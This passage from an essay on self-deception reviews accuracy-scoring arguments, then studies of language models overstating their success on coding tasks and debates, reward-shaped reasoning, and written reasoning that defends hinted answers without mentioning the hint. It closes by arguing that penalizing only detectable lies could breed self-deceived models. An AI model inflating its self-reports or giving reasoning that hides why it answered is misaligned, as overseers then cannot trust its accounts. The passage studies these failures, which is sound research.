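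Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply in *Accuracy and the Imps* that this calculation leaves out most of what Emily believes. For example, she also has a credence that the first child and a particular summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If she holds the accurate belief, this credence is 0.5, which matches the chance. If she holds the false belief, this credence is 0, although the claim is certain to be true.

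There are 2,048 possible combinations of children who are outside and children who are not. Accepting the false belief raises Emily's total loss across these combinations from just under 1 to 2. It also raises her average loss across all the claims that can be built from them from about 0.25 to 0.5, the worst possible for coherent credences. Joyce and Weatherson prove that the accurate belief also scores better under a wide class of other proper rules.

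Their proof covers only bargains that make Emily certain of a completely specific falsehood, and they suspect that milder bargains will often improve accuracy. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.5 in the first child, and Emily can ensure that all ten others come out by lowering it to 0.25. Her expected loss over the 2,048 combinations falls from about 1 to 0.625. Real tests also score only a chosen list of questions, so a forecaster may gain from a false belief that causes errors on questions outside the list.

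### Models that overestimate their own success

Language models often overrate themselves, but a high stated probability is not enough to show self-deception. The model would also need to have something that functions as a belief, and that belief would have to be distorted because holding it brought some gain.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write code for 100 difficult software tasks. Fresh copies of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

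| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A preference for their own work does not explain why the models' estimates were too high. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own, and the estimates were too high in every case. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs lowered the estimates. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for correct and faulty code, so the new wording did not help it distinguish the two. Claude's fell more for faulty code, which suggests that it had not looked hard enough for bugs in its ordinary reviews, although this difference could be due to chance.

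The problem persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone, and all of them overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Both studies measured only stated probabilities, so they show that the models' reports are too high but not whether their beliefs are too high as well.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) offers the closest parallel to the human debaters. When different models debated each other, their average stated chance of winning rose from 72.9 percent at the start to 83.3 percent at the end, although the two sides' true chances must average 50 percent. In debates between copies of the same model, it rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. This again shows only that the reports were distorted, because a model arguing a case might express confidence just because the role calls for it.

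Decisions provide the best evidence of a distorted belief. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Each model could solve half the tasks. All the models overestimated their chances, and their choices broadly fitted these estimates, so many accepted contracts they should have declined. After seeing their failures, some models became more selective and earned more, but all remained somewhat overconfident.

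Even when a false belief seems sincere, a model may state more confidence than it has. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, but its stated chances of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but a model that expected to fail more often than it said would make the same choices. A false belief is the more natural explanation for the overconfidence of models that kept accepting almost every contract.

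These beliefs did not benefit the models in the experiment, where overconfidence lost money. Earlier training might have rewarded confident answers, but Barkan and colleagues did not test this. A better test of self-deception would adapt the Munich experiment by giving one copy of a model a reason to persuade somebody of its ability, giving another copy no such reason, and comparing their decisions on bets about their own success.

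### Reasoning that defends a chosen answer

Models can also write reasoning that leads to a convenient conclusion. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a small model for one kind of choice, such as taking risks, and then instructed it to do the opposite. As training went on, the model's written reasoning increasingly justified the rewarded choices. This shows that rewards can distort the reasons a model gives, but the experiment did not measure whether the model believed them.

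Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. The models often switched to the suggested answer and defended it without mentioning the hint. The researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to predict these switches. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifier predicted the switches about as well as a separate language model that read all of the reasoning afterwards.

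The written reasoning therefore often seems to justify an answer the model was already inclined to give, and so is misleading about why the model chose it. The model may still sincerely believe the answer, since an expert's opinion is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. The hints also carried no reward, so the experiment does not show that reward distorted the model's beliefs.

A classifier of this kind might one day expose a model that knows its report is false, because its internal belief would differ from the report. It would miss a self-deceived model, whose belief and report would agree. If developers penalized only the lies they could detect, training might therefore favour models that believe their own exaggerations, much as Trivers suggested for people.
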